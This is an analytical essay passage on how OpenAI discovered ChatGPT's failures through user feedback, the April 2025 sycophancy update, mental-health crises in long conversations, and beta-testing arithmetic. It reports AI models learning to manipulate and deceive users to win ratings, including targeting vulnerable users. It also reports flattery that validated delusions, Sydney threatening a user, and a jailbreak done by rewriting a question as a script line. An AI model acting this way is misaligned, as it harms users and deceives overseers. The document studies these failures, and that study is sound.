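Researchers outside OpenAI have looked for feedback in the conversations themselves. Users can rate an answer without clicking a button, for example by replying "that's not what I meant." Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, checked a sample of chats by hand and found such explicit feedback in as many as 30%. They then automatically extracted hundreds of thousands of examples from more than a million conversations, and models trained on these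 examples improved.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) reported less encouraging results in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They used WildChat, a set of conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which covers many companies' chatbots. Training on users' criticisms of answers helped on short questions written by researchers, but not on longer, more complex questions from real users. The value of the feedback also depended heavily on the quality of the user's first prompt. When a user complains about the answer to a vague question, the problem may lie more in the question than in the answer.

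Both conversation sets come from people who used research websites and agreed to share what they wrote. These people may not resemble ChatGPT's users, but each set contains about a million conversations. A developer could also collect a lot of natural feedback by asking for consent, without opening its newest model to everyone.

Training directly on users' approval risks teaching a model to manipulate them, which is a more serious problem than noisy ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models to win positive ratings from simulated users in settings such as therapy-style conversations and trip booking. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users for a better rating. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to recognise and target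 them while treating the others normally. Further safety training helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

The experiment used simulated users, so it doesn't show how often a real product would develop manipulative behaviour, but it does show why an average rating can hide it. If 98% of users get the same answers as before and the other 2% are happier with worse ones, the average rating goes up, and the manipulative version would look slightly better in an A/B test.

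A/B tests also need a lot of answers to detect small changes. Suppose a new version raises the share of answers that get a thumbs-down from 1% to 1.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual significance level, each version would need to give about 160,000 answers. A beta with 5,000 testers could produce enough for both versions if each tester got 64 answers. Detecting a type of failure that rises from one answer in 100,000 to two would take more than two million answers from each version. Public use makes that many answers much easier to collect, but the test would still work only if someone noticed every failure.

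Ouyang and colleagues, who developed InstructGPT, had already seen that different people want different things from a model. For example, a business customer might want to maximise the time people spend on its platform, which may not be what those people want. OpenAI has been in a similar position since it launched ChatGPT, because a version that people use more often is good for its business whether or not it is better for them.

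### The disputes of 2023

Until 1 March 2023, OpenAI could train on data that businesses sent through its API unless they opted out. It then stopped using API data for training by default, but ChatGPT users still had to ask OpenAI to keep their conversations out of training.

On 20 March, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. It blamed a bug in the open-source software that connected its servers to Redis, a system that stores frequently used data for quick access. If a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, data meant for one user could reach another. Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits ChatGPT Leaked Some Payment Data, Blames Open-Source Bug* quotes OpenAI's finding that the bug might also have exposed payment information of 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour window. In *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, OpenAI apologised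 and said it had fallen short of its commitment to protect users' privacy.

The leaked data came from OpenAI's servers, not from a model repeating what it had learned, so the leak had nothing to do with training. But it reminded people that OpenAI was storing their conversations. A smaller release could also have limited the leak's effects. Heavy traffic may have made the bug easier to find, but testing the servers with simulated users would have put nobody's data at risk.

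On 31 March, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced that it had ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante cited the leak, but also said that there seemed to be no legal basis for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train the models, and that OpenAI did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it on 28 April after adding privacy information, an age check and a form that let people in Europe object to the use of their data for training.

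Three days before the service returned, OpenAI gave users everywhere a new way to keep their conversations out of training. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Will Let Users Decide Whether AI Will Train on Their Data* (2023) described a switch in the account settings that turned off chat history. According to OpenAI's *New ways to manage your data in ChatGPT*, the company would not train on conversations started with history off. It would keep them for 30 days, review them only when needed to check for abuse, and then delete them. OpenAI presented the switch as easier than its existing way to opt out.

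Anyone who used the switch to keep a conversation out of training also lost their record of it. BGR's *ChatGPT Got A Big Privacy Upgrade* called this first version "pretty terrible" and said OpenAI had added controls only after pressure from regulators. OpenAI later let people opt out and keep their history if they made a separate request, but the option was hard to find. In late April 2024, it added a simple way to do this in ChatGPT's settings.

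These controls probably changed what OpenAI could learn as well as how much. People who discuss their health or their marriage have more reason to opt out than people who ask for recipes. If they opt out more often, the training data will underrepresent the subjects where a bad answer can do the most harm.

### The rules in December 2026

OpenAI still treats consumers and businesses differently. It may currently train on what people submit to ChatGPT's personal versions, including images and files, unless they turn this off. By default, it does not train on data from its business, education and healthcare workspaces or from the API. Organisations can choose to share data, and OpenAI invites API customers to contribute feedback, test results or their ordinary traffic.

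Opting out of training applies to new conversations, except those the user rates. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that if someone who has opted out clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company may train on the entire conversation. A thumbs-down prompted by one sentence could therefore let OpenAI train on a long personal exchange.

Users can also start a temporary chat, which OpenAI does not train on unless they save it as a regular chat and their settings allow training. OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Even when users opt out of training, authorised staff and contractors may read their conversations to investigate abuse, provide support or deal with legal matters.

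With these defaults, the general public is probably OpenAI's main source of new conversations for training, because the company chose to exempt businesses unless they opt in. Beta testers could agree to share their conversations, as InstructGPT's customers did.

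## What did long and emotional conversations reveal, and why only in 2025?

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. By the end of October, OpenAI had said that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and had estimated how many users showed signs of psychosis, suicidal planning or unusual attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had been open to the public for almost three years by then, and OpenAI's staff had debated AI companions earlier still, in the GPT-3 years.

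### The April update

OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness over the following year. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company often tests many small training changes separately before combining them in one model. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats, and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

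One change added a reward based on users' ratings, which was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward, which had limited sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a sycophantic model may exploit "quirks in the human evaluators" to look better without giving better answers.

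A small change in the relative weights of the rewards used in training can be enough to push a chatbot towards flattery. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.4, while the reward based on ratings scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings count for 30% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.57 to 0.55. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.60 to 0.56, and training favours it. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI says that the relative weights of its rewards shape the model's behaviour.

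Before the launch, the new model generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test cases, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, so they were unlikely to reveal that a chatbot was too agreeable with sincere users. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although it had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

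Experts at OpenAI also tried the model by hand. Some said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh their unease against the good test results, and it launched the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone the next day. The company had expected the update to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance. Users complained that ChatGPT had become a yes-man. *Artificial Sweeteners* (Winecoff, 2025) mentions reports that the model encouraged people to stop taking their medication or to lash out at strangers. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder, and ChatGPT wrote affirmations that praised hunger. Sam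 Altman called the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", which Winecoff thought played down the danger.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it had hoped. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, a second post said that several changes together may have caused the problem, and described this as an early assessment. Neither post compares the model with a version trained without the ratings, so it is unclear how much of the flattery they caused.

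OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, announce small updates, and let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase before release.

The alpha phase is a form of limited access. A few experts had just come closer to identifying the problem than a larger group of ordinary users, whose clicks recorded only whether they liked the model. Yet OpenAI also concluded that real use helps it notice subtle problems its tests miss. That was true here, but the tests missed the problem partly because none of them looked for it.

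### Earlier warnings

OpenAI had warned of "sycophantic AIs" in February 2023, though only as a risk of customisation. In October 2023, *Towards Understanding*, an Anthropic paper, measured sycophancy in assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, so researchers could test for it eighteen months before the April 2025 update. OpenAI's Model Spec also discouraged sycophancy, and the company says its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while.

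Hill and Valentino-DeVries's *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, reports that Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of strange emails in March 2025. The senders said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. These emails came before the April update, so the update can't have caused the conversations they described, and restoring an earlier version of the model was unlikely to solve the whole problem.

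The newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* relays its report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns about that spring's model, and that OpenAI overruled the team after A/B tests showed users kept coming back. OpenAI describes the events more mildly, saying that some testers thought the model felt slightly off and that users' positive signals decided the matter. The two accounts may describe the same decision, since OpenAI's A/B tests measure patterns of use as well as ratings.

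Reporters found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The cases show how serious the problem could be, but not how common it was, because nobody knows how many similar cases the reporters missed. They also don't show how many of these people would have had a crisis without ChatGPT.

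### What OpenAI and MIT measured

OpenAI had begun to study emotional use before those emails arrived. Hill and Valentino-DeVries trace its first study of this kind to advanced voice mode, a May 2024 feature that lets people talk with ChatGPT aloud. Working with the MIT Media Lab, OpenAI analysed real conversations and ran a survey and a randomised trial.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole project. The researchers analysed more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them. A language model first checked each conversation for five broad themes: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and possible dependence. If it found one, it answered more specific questions, such as whether ChatGPT had called the user by a pet name. In a preliminary sample from October and November 2024, most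 of these signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text.

The researchers then followed about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode for three months. Even in this group, most people showed most of the signs in fewer than 1% of their conversations. But the signs appeared regularly among the top tenth, and a few users showed them in more than half of their conversations. Emotional language became less common or stayed level for most users, while a small group used more and more of it. The researchers could not tell from the data whether ChatGPT or something else in these users' lives had caused this.

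The survey received 4,076 replies in November 2024. Only a minority of respondents considered ChatGPT a friend, though heavy users were slightly more likely to. People chose whether to answer, so the replies may not represent heavy users or other users well.

For the trial, the researchers recruited 2,539 people and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, but only 981 finished. They randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one of three topic conditions (personal topics, practical topics or no set topic), which made nine groups. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

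On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the trial but also socialised less. Those who used ChatGPT for longer were lonelier, socialised less and showed more signs of dependence. The researchers did not control how long people used it, so this doesn't show that long use made anyone lonely, since lonely people may use a chatbot more. Everyone in the trial had ChatGPT, so the results also can't show what would have happened without it.

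Fang, Liu and colleagues' *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, the first full report of the trial, is dated 25 March 2025. Phang and colleagues summarise it as finding that, after adjusting for time spent, voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users, while people who discussed personal topics were lonelier but less dependent than those with no set topic. This adjustment is risky because the type of chatbot may itself affect how long people use it. A revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects from the type of chatbot or conversation.

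The trial is therefore weak evidence about whether ChatGPT harms people. Most participants stayed close to the minimum of five minutes a day, and a person who talks to a chatbot for hours every night could be affected very differently. The project does show that OpenAI could detect emotional use automatically by late 2024, and knew that a small minority of users accounted for much of it.

In April 2025, Phang and colleagues warned that a chatbot might flatter users to get better ratings, citing the experiment by Williams and colleagues with simulated users. That same month, OpenAI released a model it had trained partly on ratings.

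### Why long conversations are harder

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI admitted that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows longer. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of a user who mentions suicide. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline at first, but after many messages it could give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

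OpenAI did not explain why this happens. One likely reason is that a language model bases each answer on the whole conversation so far. If most of its safety training consists of short exchanges, a conversation resembles that training less as it gets longer, and the model may follow the pattern of the chat rather than its safety training.

Long conversations would produce more failures even if the safeguards did not weaken. Suppose each ChatGPT reply to a person in distress has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsafe, regardless of what came before. The chance of at least one unsafe reply is then about 1% in a conversation of ten replies and about 63% in a conversation of 1,000. A test that uses only short conversations would miss nearly all of this risk, and any weakening of the safeguards would add to it.

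OpenAI also said that its classifiers had failed to block some answers because they rated them as less serious than they were. It said it had concentrated on acute self-harm, so ChatGPT could fail to recognise other kinds of crisis. If someone said they felt invincible after two nights without sleep and could drive around the clock, ChatGPT might have treated it as play and responded with a curiosity that encouraged them.

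OpenAI wrote this after what it called "heartbreaking cases". In one of them, a teenager named Adam Raine discussed suicide with ChatGPT before he killed himself. His family's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with Raine, six times more often than he did, according to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*. The count suggests that the subject came up far too often for a single referral to be an adequate response. It doesn't settle whether the answers were harmful, because a message that recommends a suicide helpline also mentions suicide.

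OpenAI did not discuss the lawsuit in its post. It said it had trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions and to direct people to help, but acknowledged that its systems had sometimes not behaved as intended. It also denied that its goal was to hold people's attention.

In September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* set out a 120-day plan to add parental controls and send some sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI had found that these models applied its safety rules more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

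### The estimates of October 2025

On 27 October, OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users showed signs of these problems. The percentages below come from its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The numbers of people are based on an assumed 800 million weekly users. *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (Zeff, 2025) gives a slightly higher figure for weekly users.

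| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. For suicide, the share of users includes only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones.

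To produce these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of each problem, asked mental health experts to review them, and used an automated system to look for matching conversations. OpenAI said these conversations are so rare that small differences in method could change the results significantly.

Suppose 0.02% of users show signs of psychosis or mania. A system that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else would flag about 0.07% of users, and most of those would be false alarms. If the true share were 0.2%, a system that caught only 35% of cases and raised no false alarms would also flag 0.07%. The same figure could therefore come from true rates that differ by a factor of ten. OpenAI did not publish its system's error rates or say whether it had corrected for them.

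Psychosis and suicidal thoughts are common enough that any product with 800 million users will have many users who experience them, so even a perfect count would not show whether ChatGPT makes them more likely. To find out, researchers would have to compare ChatGPT users with similar people who don't use it, or follow the same people over time. The share of users affected over a year could also be much higher than the share in any one week.

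Along with the estimates, OpenAI reported that in recent real conversations, a new version of GPT-5 fell short of the company's guidelines about 65% less often than the August version on psychosis and suicide, and about 80% less often on emotional reliance. On an automated test of difficult mental health conversations, the new version scored 92%, up from 27% for the August version.

The jump on the automated test probably exaggerates the gain. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built its new tests around cases where existing models did not yet give ideal answers. This puts the older model at a disadvantage, as with the tests made from GPT-3.5's errors.

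Clinicians provided a more independent check, though they were working with OpenAI. They reviewed more than 1,800 answers and judged that the new GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones than GPT-4o. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, about as often as the people who had labelled InstructGPT's answers. If clinicians disagree this often, a thumbs-up from a person in crisis is a very poor measure of whether an answer was good for them.

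OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for later models.

### New findings and safeguards in 2026

By 2026 there was experimental evidence that flattery can affect how people judge their own behaviour. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes two experiments in which people who had encountered a sycophantic AI were more likely to think they were right and less likely to say they should apologise or change. They were also more likely to say they would use the AI again. If they did, the model would do better in an A/B test that measures return visits.

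In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a safeguard for risks that only become clear over time. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a separate model writes short notes, called safety summaries, when a conversation suggests a serious risk of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. ChatGPT can use these notes in later chats, for example if someone mentions suicidal thoughts in one chat and then asks an apparently harmless question in another. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and says they are not a general memory of the user.

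OpenAI tested its updates on conversations designed to resemble dangerous situations. Safe answers in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations, the gains with the default model were 39% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI doesn't give the starting levels, so a reader can't tell how many unsafe answers remain. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy, and an error in a summary could make ChatGPT treat a harmless user as dangerous.

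### Three explanations for the delay

Some of the delay may have been unavoidable. A delusion can take weeks to develop, and ChatGPT's memory can sometimes make sycophancy worse. OpenAI said in May 2025 that people were asking for deeply personal advice more than it had seen even a year before. This fits Chatterji and colleagues' finding that personal messages grew faster than work messages.

But the number of users can't explain the whole delay. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users in January 2023. If half of them used it in a given week and 0.07% of those showed signs of psychosis or mania, that would already have been 35,000 people. Either the rate was much lower then, perhaps because people used ChatGPT differently, or OpenAI failed to notice them. The number of users doesn't explain the delay in recognising flattery at all, since users noticed it in the April update within days.

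It seems more likely that OpenAI had much of the evidence but did not look for it. Anthropic's researchers had measured sycophancy in 2023, and OpenAI was already using GPT-4 to apply written policies to text that August. It could have tried the same method to find signs of delusion once someone had written the policy. But its safety work concentrated on forbidden requests and malicious users, and a person who gradually comes to believe that ChatGPT has revealed a secret of the universe may never ask for anything forbidden. According to the *Times*, OpenAI did not see how widespread disturbing conversations were.

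OpenAI could fairly reply that the right test is easier to identify in hindsight. In 2023 it had to deal with jailbreaks, invented facts and political bias, and few people were asking it to measure emotional attachment. It had begun studying this by late 2024, before most of the public criticism. This defence is stronger for the early years than for April 2025, when OpenAI had relevant research but had not made it part of the release process.

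Commercial pressure may explain why OpenAI gave too little weight to the warnings it had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company was under enormous pressure to justify its valuation. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* describes a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 that listed interactions with real people among ChatGPT's competition. OpenAI says it doesn't measure success by time spent, but its A/B tests included patterns of use, and it gave good results in those tests more weight than the experts' unease.

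However, OpenAI withdrew the April update within days, even though users in the A/B test had liked it. A company that cared only about engagement might have kept it, unless it expected the bad publicity to hurt it more than losing the engagement would. Commercial pressure is also a better explanation for the launch than for the lack of a sycophancy test. OpenAI could have run that test and still released the model, though a company is perhaps less likely to look for a fault in something its customers seem to enjoy.

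The missing test and the reliance on users' approval together explain most of what happened with the April update. The delusions and crises in long conversations are harder to explain, because they may really have become more common as people began to use ChatGPT for different things.

OpenAI could investigate the delay by running its October 2025 detection system on the conversations it still has from 2023 and 2024. If signs of psychosis were much rarer then, and appeared mainly after months of use, some of the delay was unavoidable. If they were about as common, OpenAI had not looked for them. The comparison could be skewed because people who delete their conversations may differ from those who keep them.

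Internal records would help distinguish neglect from commercial motives. They could show when staff first proposed a test for sycophancy or delusions, who turned it down and why. The records would be especially useful if they showed what OpenAI did when a change made ChatGPT safer but people used it less. Lawsuits may make some of them public. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the *Times* investigation, asks whether the safer chatbot will undermine OpenAI's growth. If it does, OpenAI's response will be better evidence of its priorities than its two accounts of the April update.

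## Could a smaller release have found the same problems?

Many of the problems that ChatGPT's users exposed were common enough to appear among a few thousand people. A smaller release could still have missed them if it had attracted the wrong testers or if nobody had acted on their complaints. OpenAI and Microsoft both ran limited tests of similar products in 2022, which give some idea of what OpenAI could have learned from a smaller release.

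### How many users it takes to see a failure

Suppose a failure affects a share p of users, and one user having it doesn't affect whether another does. The chance that none of n users has the failure is then (1 − p)^n. A developer needs about 3/p users to bring that chance down to 5%, which gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a beta with 2,000 people who resembled ChatGPT's later users would probably have included at least one such person in its first week, and three on average.

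Measuring how common a problem is takes far more users than finding it. To estimate the same rate, p, to within a tenth of its value, again with 95% confidence, OpenAI would need about 384/p users, or 256,000.

| Share of users affected | Users needed to see one case | Users needed to measure the rate to within a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 38,000 |
| 0.15% | 2,000 | 256,000 |
| 0.07% | 4,300 | 550,000 |
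| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 38 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3.8 billion |

Only a public release could supply enough people for the rarest failures in the table, but a developer can usually manage without a precise measurement of the more common ones. OpenAI would have treated suicidal users much the same if they had made up 0.13% of users instead of 0.15%. Estimating that share to within a third would take about 23,000 users, and OpenAI's API already had tens of thousands of developers in early 2021.

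These figures assume someone notices every case. If a detector catches only a share s of cases, the number of users needed to see one rises to 3/(s × p). For the 0.15% rate, that means 4,000 users if the detector catches half the cases and 20,000 if it catches one in ten.

Detectors also raise false alarms, which are easier to deal with in a small test. Suppose a detector catches half of the cases and wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. Among 4,000 users, it would flag about five, two of them wrongly, and one employee could read all five conversations in a day. Among 800 million users, it would flag about a million, 400,000 of them wrongly.

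One suicidal person among 2,000 users might look like a tragedy unrelated to the chatbot. OpenAI might need ten cases to see what they had in common, and it would need about 10,500 users to be 95% sure of getting at least ten in a week.

A small beta can't always make up for its size by running longer. If the same people show signs of a crisis every week, following 200 people for ten weeks reveals much less than following 2,000 for one. The number of people matters less for faults that can affect anyone, such as invented facts. If 200 people ask 50 questions each, the chatbot gives 10,000 answers that could contain an invented fact.

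### What extra testers can't fix

The arithmetic also holds only if testers resemble the people who will use the finished product. If suicidal planning were a fifth as common among beta testers as among the public, OpenAI would need 10,000 testers instead of 2,000. If the beta excluded everyone under 18, it would reveal nothing about teenagers, however many adults took part.

Offenders also have reasons to avoid a beta. OpenAI can ask testers to act as fraudsters, but the testers will try only what they think a fraudster would try.

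Some harms take time to develop. If a delusion grows over three months of nightly conversations, a one-month test won't reveal it, even with a million participants. OpenAI's trial with the MIT Media Lab lasted 28 days. A year-long beta with 5,000 people would have had a better chance of revealing it. That is 0.5% of the million people who signed up for ChatGPT in its first five days.

Other effects arise only when many people have the same tool. OpenAI could have learned from a beta that ChatGPT wrote passable school essays, but not how teachers would respond once every pupil could generate one. Jailbreaks also spread more easily after a public release, because someone who found one could post it on Twitter and thousands of people could try it that day.

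However, 3/p overstates how many testers a developer needs if the testers are deliberately looking for faults. The formula applies when a developer waits for a failure to turn up in ordinary use. Someone who goes looking can find a very rare failure on the first day, as Nathan Labenz did when he got around GPT-4's refusals by rewriting a forbidden question as a line in a script. But testers tend to find the kinds of failure they had in mind.

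### Forecasting failures that haven't happened yet

A developer may also be able to predict rare failures before they happen. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by Anthropic researchers, proposed a way to do this from a small set of test prompts.

A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a prompt 999 times and comply the next time. Testers ordinarily try a prompt once and, if the chatbot refuses, treat the prompt as safe. Jones and colleagues instead estimate each prompt's "elicitation probability", the chance that an answer to it will show the unwanted behaviour.

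They then look at the ten prompts with the highest probabilities. Let Q(n) be the probability that only the worst one in n prompts reaches. Jones and colleagues found that, for large n, it roughly follows this pattern:

−ln Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−k)

The constants C and k come from fitting a line to the ten worst prompts, after taking logarithms. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 works once in 100 million attempts, and the worst in 1,000 works once in 10,000. The number of zeros has halved, from eight to four. If it halves again with every tenfold increase in prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 will work once in 100 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 will work once in ten. In this invented example, a developer could test 1,000 prompts, see no failures and still have good reason to expect one after release.

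To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, asking how to make it. They made forecasts from a small part of each set and compared them with the results from a much larger part. 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability when they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000.

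A factor of ten is a loose standard, since a forecast of 1% would count as a success if the truth were 0.1% or 10%. Across all their settings, 72% of forecasts met it, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the others must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk in only 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Overestimates are safer, because an underestimate may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

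Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful answer. This takes little compute but misses other equally harmful answers. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and searched them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time.

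They also gave a model 100,000 sets of instructions for jobs in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by an average of five percentage points. Nobody was trying to provoke the model, so the method may also work for ordinary users. The researchers cautioned that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions might not reflect its behavior in open-ended conversations.

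The method covers only an increase in the number of prompts. The forecasts were for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as the test set, and the small and large sets always contained the same kind of prompt. Jones and colleagues did not study people who change their approach after a refusal, as jailbreak writers do. They suggested that a small beta could supply realistic prompts, though it could not show how use would change later.

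This paper was not available in 2022, but OpenAI could still have asked ChatGPT the same question many times and counted the failures. It would have needed to choose which behaviour to count. OpenAI was already worried that ChatGPT might explain how to make a weapon, so it could have used the method to estimate how often that would happen, but the method would not have alerted the company to flattery as a new concern.

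### DALL·E 2's capped preview

In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, OpenAI gave a limited number of trusted users access to its image generator DALL·E 2. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that they had made more than 3 million images by 18 May. OpenAI then began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from its waitlist. Platformer's *How DALL-E could power a creative revolution* reported that the preview had users "in the low thousands" when OpenAI was hoping to expand at that rate. If there were 3,000 users, 3 million images would be about 1,000 each, so a small group can produce a great deal of material.

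OpenAI's systems flagged less than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly. Reviewers confirmed about 30% of those as violations and deactivated the accounts responsible. That is fewer than one confirmed violation in about 6,700 images. In the same month, OpenAI improved its text filters and adjusted its system for detecting violations. Users also reported sensitive and biased images, and OpenAI used these reports to develop and evaluate a technique for making DALL·E's pictures of people more diverse.

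OpenAI used the DALL·E preview to measure the rate of violations and the share of false alarms, and to improve its filters. It has published less than this about many aspects of ChatGPT. OpenAI called this approach "phased deployment based on learning". It moved DALL·E to a larger beta in July and opened it to everyone in September.

The violation rate was probably low more because of the users than because of the product. OpenAI had chosen people it trusted, and they could lose access that many others wanted. It had also asked them not to share realistic images that included faces, which kept some of the most harmful uses out of the test. The rate also includes only violations that the system or a person detected. OpenAI can use a preview like this to find bias and fix filters, but not to predict how many people will try to make fake photographs of politicians once anyone can join.

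### The Bing test in India

Microsoft launched a new version of its Bing search engine in February 2023, with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. A week later, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose had a two-hour conversation with it. The chatbot called itself Sydney, declared its love for him and tried to convince him that he was unhappy in his marriage. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab" (Mollman, 2023, *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing have OpenAI and Microsoft*).

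But someone had reported similar behaviour almost three months earlier. On 23 November 2022, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had become rude. According to her post, when she warned that she might report it, it replied that nobody would listen to her and that she was "irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, notes that Fortune could not verify the replies but that they resembled those Roose and others had received. Willison (2023) pointed out that the complaint predated ChatGPT by a week.

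Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was the old codename of a chat feature it began testing in India in late 2020. It said the feature used earlier models and the test had helped inform its work on the new Bing. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, claimed that Sydney had drawn "literally zero negative feedback of this type" over a year in several markets. He later conceded that the company's analysis seemed to have missed some complaints (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*). Another forum user had written that Microsoft should fix the bot completely or remove it. The customer service representative who replied on the forum did not seem to understand the complaint and asked whether it was about Bing.

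It is unclear which model Gupta was using. The Indian news site Madhyamam, citing a *New Yorker* investigation, reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India against OpenAI's advice and without clearance from a safety board the two companies shared. Microsoft reportedly denied at first that the tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed that they had. If Gupta's replies came from GPT-4, a limited test exposed a serious fault in the model months before its official release.

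Scott's remark doesn't show that Microsoft needed a wide release, because the new Bing was open only to a limited set of users when Roose had the conversation that made headlines. Scott was right in a narrow sense, since a test with people in India isn't a laboratory test.

Jordi Ribas, a Microsoft vice president, wrote in February 2023 that very long chats could confuse the model and lead to a tone that Microsoft had not intended. Microsoft responded by limiting the number of exchanges. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations. Microsoft had been worried about accuracy and tone rather than safeguards, but its experience gave OpenAI a good reason to test long conversations two and a half years earlier.

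### When nobody acts on a warning

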